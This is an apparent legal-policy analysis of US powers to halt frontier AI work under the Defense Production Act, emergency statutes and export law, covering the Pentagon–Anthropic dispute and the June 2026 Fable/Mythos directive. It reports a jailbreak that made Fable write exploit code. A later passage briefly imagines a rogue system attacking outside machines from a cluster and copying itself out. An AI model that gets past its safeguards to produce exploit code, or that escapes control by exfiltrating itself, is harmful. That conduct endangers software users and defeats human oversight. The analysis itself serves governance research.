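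The order would also take effect before any judge reviewed it. Anyone who willfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for SpaceX, but executives tend to take the prison term seriously. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge could grant within days. By then the run would already have stopped.

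The executive branch can use the Defense Production Act quickly. On April 3, 2020, President Trump told emergency officials to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. Their allocation rule took effect four days later and let them hold export shipments while they decided what to do with the goods. An AI order would need a written finding, probably from the defense or homeland security secretary, that it served a national defense program. The Commerce Department would also have to write a plan. It seems possible to do this in a few days if lawyers had already prepared drafts, and in a few weeks if they hadn't.

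### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The government came close to using Title I against an AI developer in February 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic's contract ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

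Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply more, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about whether the president can order a halt, but it does show how lawyers would argue over Title I. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made, one for Claude without the contractual restrictions and one for a Claude retrained to drop its own safeguards.

If the Pentagon wanted only the restrictions lifted, it could argue that it was buying the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Bullock thought neither argument was a "slam dunk," and Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording slightly favors the government.

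Retraining would be much harder to compel because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can make a company accept orders for things it doesn't normally make, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and it didn't. The government's best argument from the text is that the Act defines services to include developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the problem to the FBI's iPhone cases against Apple. He thinks the government would have a stronger case here because the Act expressly grants a power to compel, but that judges might still balk.

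A president who wanted safeguards added instead of removed would face the same question. Title I might not let him order a developer to retrain Grok to refuse to discuss pathogens. An order to stop using the chips at least would not require engineers to build anything.

The Friday deadline passed without an order under the Act. The government instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage, and began removing Claude from defense work. Rozenshtein had already noticed that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling the company a risk while threatening to use a law that presupposes its technology is essential. An order to halt a model would raise a similar problem, since officials would be using a law meant to secure useful things to stop something they considered too dangerous to run.

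Anthropic sued, and the first rulings differed. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation, finding that it was probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while it considered the case. The court sided with the military because it gave more weight to the prospect of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war than to one company's financial losses.

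Neither court was interpreting the Defense Production Act. But the San Francisco ruling suggests that a developer might defeat a Title I order by showing that officials wanted to punish it. The Washington ruling suggests that judges will hesitate to block one when the Pentagon says it needs computing for a war. Anthropic lost a customer and some reputation because of the designation, but it could still train Claude and sell it to anyone else.

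The threat may have been useful to the Pentagon even without an order. Baker observes that a power the government only might have can be enough to get a company to agree. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by then, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. A president who wanted a short pause could make the same kind of threat, and some companies would probably accept the pause rather than litigate for a year. The threat would work less well on a company that valued its next model more than its relations with the White House.

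### The 2023 reporting rule

The government has used the Act on AI developers once, to collect information. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on Title VII to make companies report on the training of very large models, the security of the weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. Companies also had to report the location and size of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly what 100,000 of the best AI chips of the day could do.

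The reporting requirement would easily have covered Colossus 2. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent rule. Republicans had called the requirement an overreach, but the Trump administration later threatened to use Title I.

The power behind the rule still exists and could help the government carry out a halt. Under Title VII, the president can demand any information he thinks necessary or appropriate to enforce the Act, and officials can inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. Inspectors with access to the job logs could find out which training run to name in an order and when it was due to finish, then check whether the company had really ended it.

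A company that refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000, and the law also allows imprisonment. Congress required officials to keep most of what they collect confidential, which makes companies somewhat more willing to cooperate. But information demanded under Title VII must relate to the Act's own purposes, so a reporting rule meant to prepare for a general ban on training would be open to challenge.

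### Orders that keep a cluster running

Title I suits an order to continue work much better than an order to stop it. In April 2020, when local health officials were closing meatpacking plants because of coronavirus outbreaks, President Trump invoked the Act to help keep them open. The agriculture secretary never issued a formal directive, but companies used the order to argue that the federal government wanted them to stay open.

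A rated order for Grok could help SpaceX in a similar way at Southaven. Section 707 shields a company from "damages or penalties" that result from obeying an order under the Act. SpaceX could argue that it had to run the turbines to deliver computing to the Pentagon. The argument wouldn't excuse months of emissions before the order, and the words "damages or penalties" don't obviously cover an injunction. But it would give a judge already worried about national security another reason to leave the turbines on.

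### The December 11 deadline

Congress never made the core of the Act permanent. It has reauthorized the law at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, and has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress renewed the powers until September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending law then extended them to December 11. The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it was signed in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

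As of December 5, 2026, the president has all of the powers described here for six more days. A few sections have no expiry date, according to the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*.

| Part of the Act | What it does | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Title I, section 101 | Priority for defense orders, allocation | Expires on December 11 |
| Title III | Loans, purchases and subsidies | Expires on December 11 |
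| Section 705 | Demands for information, inspections | Expires on December 11 |
| Section 706 | Injunctions against violations | Expires on December 11 |
| Section 104 | Bars wage and price controls that Congress hasn't authorized | Stays in force |
| Section 707 | Protects companies that obey orders | Stays in force |
| Section 708 | Voluntary agreements among companies | Stays in force |
| Section 721 | Review of foreign purchases of US companies | Stays in force |

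Only two of the Act's permanent sections could help halt AI work, and neither would do much against an owner determined to continue. Section 721 lets the president block or unwind a foreign investment that threatens national security. That might matter for a developer with foreign shareholders, but it only affects who owns the company, and the chips could keep running under new owners.

Section 708 lets companies make agreements for national defense purposes with the government's approval, and gives them a defense if someone sues them under antitrust law. Without that defense, rival developers might worry that an agreement to pause training together would look like a cartel. Emergency officials took about five months to set up such an agreement for medical supplies in 2020. But an agreement binds only the companies that sign it, so a developer that refused to stop could stay out.

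The government would still have some powers during a lapse. In the 1991 Gulf War, which fell within the first of those gaps, President George H. W. Bush used other statutes, including the military draft law, to put the armed forces' orders first. A computing contract that SpaceX had already accepted would probably survive a lapse, because the Act preserves commitments made under it. An allocation order forbidding a training run doesn't look like such a commitment, so a developer would have a good argument for restarting the run on December 12.

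Another short extension is the most likely outcome. In late November Congress still had to pass either full-year spending bills or another stopgap by the same date, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a Breaking Defense report. In July the House voted 216 to 212 to pass its version of the annual defense bill, which would extend the Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

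A separate House bill, H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would change the powers as well as extend them. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but as of August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. An amendment drafted in June and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have added the bill's changes to the defense bill.

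H.R. 7688 would make a halt under Title I somewhat harder. An order would have to be "necessary" for national defense, whereas today it only has to be "appropriate." Controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market could last only a year, with a possible 180-day extension. The maximum fine for disobeying Title I would rise to $100,000, which is still negligible for SpaceX. The bill would also create a subcommittee to study how technologies including AI affect national defense, but it could not issue orders.

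The biggest change would be that the president could use Title I only to address a declared natural disaster, a public health emergency or a national emergency that he had declared himself. A rogue AI wouldn't normally qualify as either of the first two, so he would have to declare a national emergency, which he can do the same day with a signature.

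## Do national-emergency powers reach a domestic AI developer?

A president can declare a national emergency with a signature, and no statute defines what counts as one. But the declaration alone gives him no power over an AI developer. It only lets him use powers that Congress has granted in other laws. Two of those laws come closest to reaching a privately owned cluster, one written to deal with foreign threats and the other to control communications, mostly in wartime.

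### What a declaration does

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president sends a proclamation to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. He must name the statutes that he or his officials will use. The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it. *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) cites a count of 150 statutory powers that a declaration can make available. Many of them apply only to a particular kind of emergency.

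A president could therefore declare a national emergency over an AI training run, but the developer could lawfully continue until the president found a statute that covered it.

### The energy emergency

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, saying that the country's energy supply was inadequate and that demand from new technology would make it much worse. He told agencies to use any emergency powers they had to speed up energy projects other than wind and solar.

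The Interior Department then shortened environmental reviews to about 14 days for those that can take a year and about 28 days for those that can take two years. The Energy Department ordered several coal plants to stay open past their retirement dates, partly because it expected data centers to need so much electricity. So far, this emergency has mostly helped AI developers.

The coal orders relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which has its own test for an emergency. Kranz points out that the president's declaration was neither necessary nor sufficient for the Energy Department to use that section. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the first order, which covered the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. Its decision, *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), limits section 202(c) to a risk of substantial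 harm from a power shortage that calls for immediate action by the department itself, not by the states. Campbell's owner had spent years planning to replace the plant, with the approval of state regulators and the regional grid operator.

The judges could decide the case from the wording of section 202(c), without ruling on whether the president was right to declare an emergency. The decision didn't change the department's behavior much. Hours later, the energy secretary issued another order, for a coal plant in Washington state (Daly 2026, *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open*).

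A more direct challenge has moved slowly. The Climate Litigation Database's *Washington v. Trump* records that 15 states sued in May 2025 over the faster permits. E&E News' *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency* reports that the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the harm was speculative and that the states could contest individual permits. The judge said the case raised the wider problem of how courts should handle "a single executive directive that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions," according to Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*. A developer ordered to stop training would get into court more easily, because the order would name it and the harm would be obvious.

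### Foreign threats and foreign property

Presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) far more than any other emergency statute. It is the legal basis for most US economic sanctions. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which IEEPA was the only or main statute behind 65 of 71 declared emergencies.

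To use IEEPA, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. A model that a US company trains in Memphis doesn't obviously fit. The government could argue that foreign spies are trying to steal the weights, or that foreign criminals will use the finished model. It might not need a new declaration, because President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad in 2015, and later presidents have renewed it. In 2023 the Biden administration relied on that emergency when it proposed making cloud providers check the identity of foreign customers and report some of their large training runs.

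Any order must also "deal with" the threat the president declared. The US trade court struck down some of President Trump's 2025 tariffs partly on this ground, holding that taxing a country's goods to pressure its government didn't deal with drug smuggling. If the declared threat were foreign theft of model weights, a developer could argue that better security would deal with it and a halt would not.

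The next condition is that a foreign country or foreign national must have "any interest" in the property. The president may regulate or prohibit the use or transfer of such property, and other dealings in it. He may also freeze it while officials investigate, before they have proved anything. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, a much heavier penalty than under the Defense Production Act.

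IEEPA can shut down an American organization quickly. In December 2001 the Treasury Department froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity that it accused of funding Hamas, and federal agents removed its computers and furniture. The charity argued that no foreigner owned its property. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the freeze, ruling that a foreign interest in property didn't have to be legal ownership.

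Freezing a company in the same way would hurt it badly, because Americans, including its bank, gas supplier and utility, would have to stop doing business with it. An owner that had escaped the private cutoff would then face a government order forcing all its suppliers to cut it off at once.

### A developer with foreign investors

SpaceX has some foreign shareholders. Before the merger, xAI had raised money from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, among others, and since the share sale in June foreigners have been able to buy SpaceX stock on the open market. The Treasury's sanctions rules define an interest in property very broadly, including indirect interests. Government lawyers could therefore argue that Colossus 2 is property in which foreigners have an interest, and that the president may forbid its use for training.

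SpaceX would reply that shareholders own shares, not the company's chips. That is the ordinary rule in corporate law, and Treasury practice is fairly close to it. The Treasury treats a company as frozen because of its owners only if sanctioned people own at least half of it. If one foreign shareholder were enough, IEEPA would cover nearly every listed company in the United States, which Congress is unlikely to have intended.

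The charity cases don't help the government much here. The government froze the Holy Land Foundation's assets because officials said it was raising money for a foreign group. A Qatari fund's stake in SpaceX has nothing to do with whether the next Grok model is dangerous. Courts have also put constitutional limits on freezes. In 2009 a federal judge in Ohio ruled that the Treasury needed a warrant to freeze an American charity's assets during an investigation, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court reached a similar result two years later.

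The government has a better case for restricting SpaceX's foreign dealings. It could freeze a particular investor's shares, which wouldn't stop any computing, or bar SpaceX from selling Grok to customers abroad. A ban on foreign sales might also cut off domestic users. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality.

But an exemption in IEEPA protects much of this business. The president can't use the law to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly," the import or export of information or informational materials, such as publications, films and news feeds. In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to restrict TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and two federal judges blocked the restrictions, largely because of this exemption. Grok's answers to a user in Germany look like information too. Bullock and colleagues think it is unclear whether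 the exemption covers sending model weights overseas.

The exemption is much less useful to a developer whose training run the government wants to stop. Running chips in a building in Memphis doesn't import or export anything, so SpaceX would have to rely on its argument about property.

### A developer without foreign investors

Suppose a developer has only American owners and customers and trains in its own data center, and a foreign intelligence service has been trying to steal its model weights. The president could plausibly declare an emergency, because the threat comes from abroad. He still couldn't use IEEPA to stop the training run, because no foreigner has an interest in the cluster, and trying to steal the weights doesn't give the intelligence service one.

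Congress deliberately left power over purely domestic transactions out of IEEPA. President Franklin Roosevelt had relied on IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, to close every bank in the country in March 1933. When Congress wrote IEEPA for peacetime emergencies, the House committee responsible explained that it did not include the older law's domestic power.

The president could still hinder the developer by forbidding it to import any more advanced AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan. He might also try to forbid it to employ foreign engineers, on the theory that they have an interest in their employment contracts, but I expect a judge would resist that.

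None of these measures would turn off chips that are already installed.

### What the tariff ruling changes

The most important recent decision on IEEPA is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. In February 2026 the Court ruled, six to three, that the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" imports doesn't include the power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that when Congress lets a president tax, it says so clearly.

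That reasoning doesn't protect a developer from a halt, because IEEPA's list of powers includes "prevent or prohibit." Domestic companies get more help from another passage, where Roberts described the listed powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." A developer that trains in its own building and sells only to Americans fits neither description. The Court wasn't deciding whether IEEPA reaches such a developer, but lower courts would take the sentence seriously.

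The justices split over the major questions doctrine. Roberts and two others applied it and said that emergency statutes get no exception. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the statute's words was enough to decide the case. The dissenters thought the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs, but a halt to a purely domestic training run would be hard to describe as foreign affairs. A developer without foreign ties might therefore win votes from all three groups.

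The ruling removed one emergency power but did not end the emergencies themselves. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* notes that the president ended his tariffs on countries supplying oil to Cuba but kept the emergency he had declared.

### Closing wires and radio stations

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 doesn't require foreign property. It appears in the U.S. Code under the heading "War powers of President" and has separate rules for radio and wire.

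| | Radio, section 706(c) | Wire, section 706(d) |
|---|---|---|
| What the president must proclaim | War, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency | A state or threat of war involving the United States |
| What he can close | Radio stations, and some devices that could serve as navigational aids | Any "facility or station for wire communication" |
| What else he can do | Remove the equipment, or let a federal department use it | The same |
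| When the power ends | No fixed date | At most six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress says so |

Congress added the wire power in January 1942. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended it eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The president issues the proclamation himself, and judges would be very reluctant to rule that no threat of war exists. He could probably cite one after a year in which US forces used Grok in a military campaign. He would also have to consider the closure necessary for national security and defense. The president has delegated these powers to the director of the White House science office, who could give the orders once the president issues the proclamation.

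The fiber-optic cables that connect a data center to the internet almost certainly count as wire facilities, since the Act defines wire communication to include cables and "other like" connections. The chips are a harder case because the definition also covers equipment and services "incidental to" sending messages. The government could argue that a cluster answering users' questions is part of a communication system. SpaceX would argue that the messages are incidental to the computing, which seems closer to the truth. If the cluster counted as a wire facility, the president could close the whole building and have the chips removed.

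The argument is even weaker for a cluster used only to train models. Its chips exchange signals over cables, but a judge would doubt that Congress was thinking of signals inside a computer in 1942.

The radio power is easier to trigger, because any national emergency is enough. Bullock and colleagues think it might technically cover many computers and servers, because these emit electromagnetic radiation in the range that section 706(c) covers and could be used for navigation. They note that servers connected by optical fiber may fall outside it, and they consider the power unlikely to be used for AI. Congress added the navigation wording in 1951 to deal with transmitters that an enemy might use to find its way, and AI chips are poorly suited to that use.

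Bullock and colleagues also say that no president has used section 706(c). That seems too strong, because the notes in the U.S. Code list an order on the use and control of radio stations that President Roosevelt issued three days after Pearl Harbor. But nobody has used the section against anything like a data center.

SpaceX is an unusual target because it also owns Starlink, a satellite internet network. If the government cut the cables to Colossus 2, the company could try to connect the site through its own satellites. Starlink's ground stations are plainly radio stations, so the president could close them under section 706(c).

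### What would stop if the network went down?

Cutting a cluster's outside links would not stop a training run. The training data is usually already on site, and the chips exchange their results over cables inside the building. Engineers in other cities would lose remote access, so staff in Memphis would have to look after the run. If a run used chips in both Memphis and Southaven, an order cutting the link between them would interrupt it, but the company could restart from the last checkpoint on one side of the state line.

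A deployed model is different, because people can use it only while they can reach it. Within minutes, users would lose whatever part of Grok or Claude ran at Colossus 2. Both companies also use computing elsewhere, so some service would probably continue.

Cutting the links would be most useful if a system were attacking outside computers from inside the cluster. It would end the attack from that site and keep the system from copying itself out, while leaving the machines on for investigators to examine. An employee could still carry the weights out of the building, since even a very large model would fit on a few portable drives.

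Officials would have to reach every carrier that serves the site, which is why Colgan and colleagues doubted that a forced disconnection would work in time. This would be easier for a single known building than in their scenario. The federal government already has a procedure for shutting down cell service in an area during a crisis, such as when someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. The government has published nothing similar for data centers.

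### How an emergency ends

Courts have mostly refused to decide whether an emergency is real. In 2020, in a challenge to President Trump's emergency at the southern border, a federal judge in Washington found that the National Emergencies Act gave the court no standard for judging whether an emergency exists. A developer would do better to argue that the statute the president named doesn't cover its cluster. The challengers in the tariff and coal-plant cases won with that kind of argument.

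Those victories came late. The tariffs began in February 2025, and lower courts ruled against them within months. But those courts put their rulings on hold, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled a year after the first tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Campbell plant order was almost 16 months old when the appeals court rejected it. A training run lasts weeks or months, so an unlawful order could easily outlast it. A single developer would probably get a faster ruling, because it could ask for a restraining order on the first day and show the harm the halt was causing.

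Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it. The 1976 Act originally let the two houses end an emergency without the president, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't bypass him in that way. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the border emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared in 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis.

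Under the text of section 706, Congress can still end the wire power early by a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. That provision is probably unconstitutional for the same reason. Without it, the power would last until six months after the war or threat of war ended, and the president would have a lot of influence over when it ended.

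## Can export law stop a model that is trained and run at home?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department restrict exports without a declared emergency or a judge's approval. In June 2026 the department used the Act to take two of the world's most capable AI models off the market in a single evening. But ECRA deals with goods and knowledge that go to other countries or to foreigners, and a developer can train a model in the United States without sending anything to either.

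### What counts as an export

ECRA covers "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency within the department, writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. In principle they apply to almost every product in the United States, but a company needs a license only for particular transactions, depending on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. In October 2022, BIS began adding advanced AI chips to its list of sensitive items. The Justice Department said in a court filing that the purpose was to restrict China's access to computing for its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development.

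The simplest export is a shipment abroad. The rules also cover moving a US item from one foreign country to another, and a "transfer (in-country)," which means a change of user or purpose inside a foreign country, so a sale from Texas to Tennessee doesn't count as one.

A deemed export happens inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer on a work visa studies restricted chip designs in Memphis, his employer has exported them to India. The rules don't count US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign, so many foreign-born engineers are unaffected.

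BIS can also require a single company to get a license for something it could previously do without one, by sending it what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In April 2025, for example, the government informed Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip in China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell there.

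### Friday, June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. The public got Fable, which had strong safeguards against use in hacking. A small number of trusted partners got Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming, and officials didn't object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

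Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On the evening of June 11, Amazon took the finding to the White House. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, but as far as is publicly known, it did not itself try to cut off Anthropic's computing.

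Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Digital Today, Politico reported that they had asked the company to do so voluntarily within 24 hours.

Many accounts say Anthropic had only 90 minutes to obey. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* ties that deadline to the Commerce Department's letter, while NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* cites a company spokesperson who spoke to Politico. In the most detailed account, from Axios, an Anthropic source describes a 1 p.m. phone call in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national-security threat that it didn't explain. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 with the models still online. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government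 directive to suspend access* (2026). So the 90-minute deadline was probably a demand made by phone with no legal order behind it. Once Anthropic had an order, it took about four and a half hours to cut off Fable's users.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license, until further notice, before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. The requirement included deemed exports, according to the extract in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), so Anthropic's own foreign engineers lost access too. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. A willful violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic could not reliably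 check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

### What worried the government?

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. According to Gizmodo, he didn't mention cybersecurity or Amazon's warning.

In public, officials talked mostly about the jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or pull the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Officials also complained that the company had failed to "honor" the president's new executive order on AI (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026), though that order sets up only voluntary cooperation.

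Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that the flaws Fable found were minor and already known. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was out of line with the report's findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

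Anthropic complied but objected. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts.

The government could act without first winning this argument. In court, it would have had to show that irreparable harm was likely, and Anthropic could have called Moussouris as a witness. Under the export rules, BIS judges the risk itself, and the company has to stop while it disputes the decision.

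### Getting the models back

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He let Anthropic provide Mythos to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Fable stayed under the controls.

Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. It stops the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

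Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable new models, assign staff to help test them, and set aside computing power for government research. No statute lets officials demand that an AI developer do any of this, but a company whose main product is offline has good reason to offer it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce."

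An administration official told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. A person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime."

### Is using a model an export?

The directive's legal basis, which Perez describes as unstated, became public when Bloomberg published the leaked letter on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick relied on a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a BIS regulation about products that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's use of these provisions novel.

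The military intelligence regulation is an awkward basis for a worldwide order because it concerns particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick barred every foreigner, including citizens of US allies.

The power over emerging technologies had apparently never been used, and Congress requires a process for using it that includes public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. They also asked for the evidence behind his decision and the criteria for reversing it, neither of which the department had made public.

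The bigger legal problem is that a person who types a question into Fable may not have received an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider doesn't hand over the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

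The government's best reply is that a foreign user who asks a model enough questions might obtain something close to the technology. The user could do this through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers use distillation to copy Claude's abilities. Harvard Law Review compares this to compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

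Rozenshtein suggests the narrower theory that some of Fable's answers are themselves controlled technology. An answer could contain information necessary to develop or use hacking tools that the rules already restrict. On that theory, the department could probably make Anthropic block dangerous answers to foreigners. To justify blocking every answer, it would also have to show that Anthropic's filters don't work, which the two sides disagreed about.

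Export law fits a model's weights much better than its answers. Someone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, so sending them abroad looks like an ordinary export of technology. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced models under export control in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced that rule and announced in May that it would rescind it. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. A developer that had posted its weights for anyone to download would have a strong claim to that exemption, and a license requirement would achieve little by then anyway.

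No court has decided these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive exceeded both ECRA and the sanctions law IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the suit after access returned.

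A company that sued in the future would face an extra obstacle, because ECRA exempts most of the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. The company couldn't simply argue that the decision was unreasonable or that the department had skipped the comment period. It would have to show that the department plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The argument about remote access might meet that standard, but a judge would hear it after the model had gone offline.

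### What the letter left alone

Lutnick didn't forbid Anthropic to train models. The company could have kept improving Fable and Mythos, or started on their successors, as long as no foreign person got access to the two named models. He also didn't forbid Americans to use them, and American customers lost access only as a side effect of the restriction on foreign access.

The same letter would therefore have very different effects on different developers.

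| Developer that receives the letter | What it would have to stop |
|---|---|
| Serves the public worldwide and can't check nationality | The whole service, at least until it can |
| Can reliably check its users' nationality | Service to foreigners |
| Is still training the model, with foreign engineers on the team | Those engineers' access to it |
| Is still training the model, with no foreign engineers | Nothing |

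SpaceX's public Grok service belongs in the first row, where owning Colossus 2 wouldn't help the company. But the military could probably keep using Grok on Secret and Top Secret networks, because their users generally need a security clearance and therefore US citizenship.

Developers can also prepare for the next dispute. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. These would be a nuisance, and many customers would resent showing a passport to use a chatbot. But a company that had them ready could keep a large American business running during a dispute, and the government would lose much of its leverage.

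Nationality checks also wouldn't do much for security, because a foreign intelligence service could presumably find an American to question Fable on its behalf. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that nothing in the directive stopped an American from asking Fable a question and passing the answer to a foreigner.

### A developer with no foreign staff or users

Suppose a developer trains a model in its own data center, employs only US citizens and permanent residents, and hasn't released anything. If the department sent it Lutnick's letter, the company could continue its work without a license because it isn't exporting the model to anyone. To stop it, the government would have to claim that training is an export, and I know of nothing in ECRA that supports this.

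BIS can also restrict what Americans do to help foreign weapons programs or military intelligence services, even if they export nothing. This power would cover a developer working for a hostile government, but not one training a dangerous model for its own purposes.

Few leading developers have a team like that today. Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights would make it very difficult for American companies to keep the foreign talent that AI development relies on. If the department imposed such controls during a training run, a company might lose some of the people who know how to fix problems with it. The run would probably slow down, and a small team might have to pause it. But the company could also need those employees to fix a safety problem, as Rozenshtein notes about Anthropic's foreign engineers.

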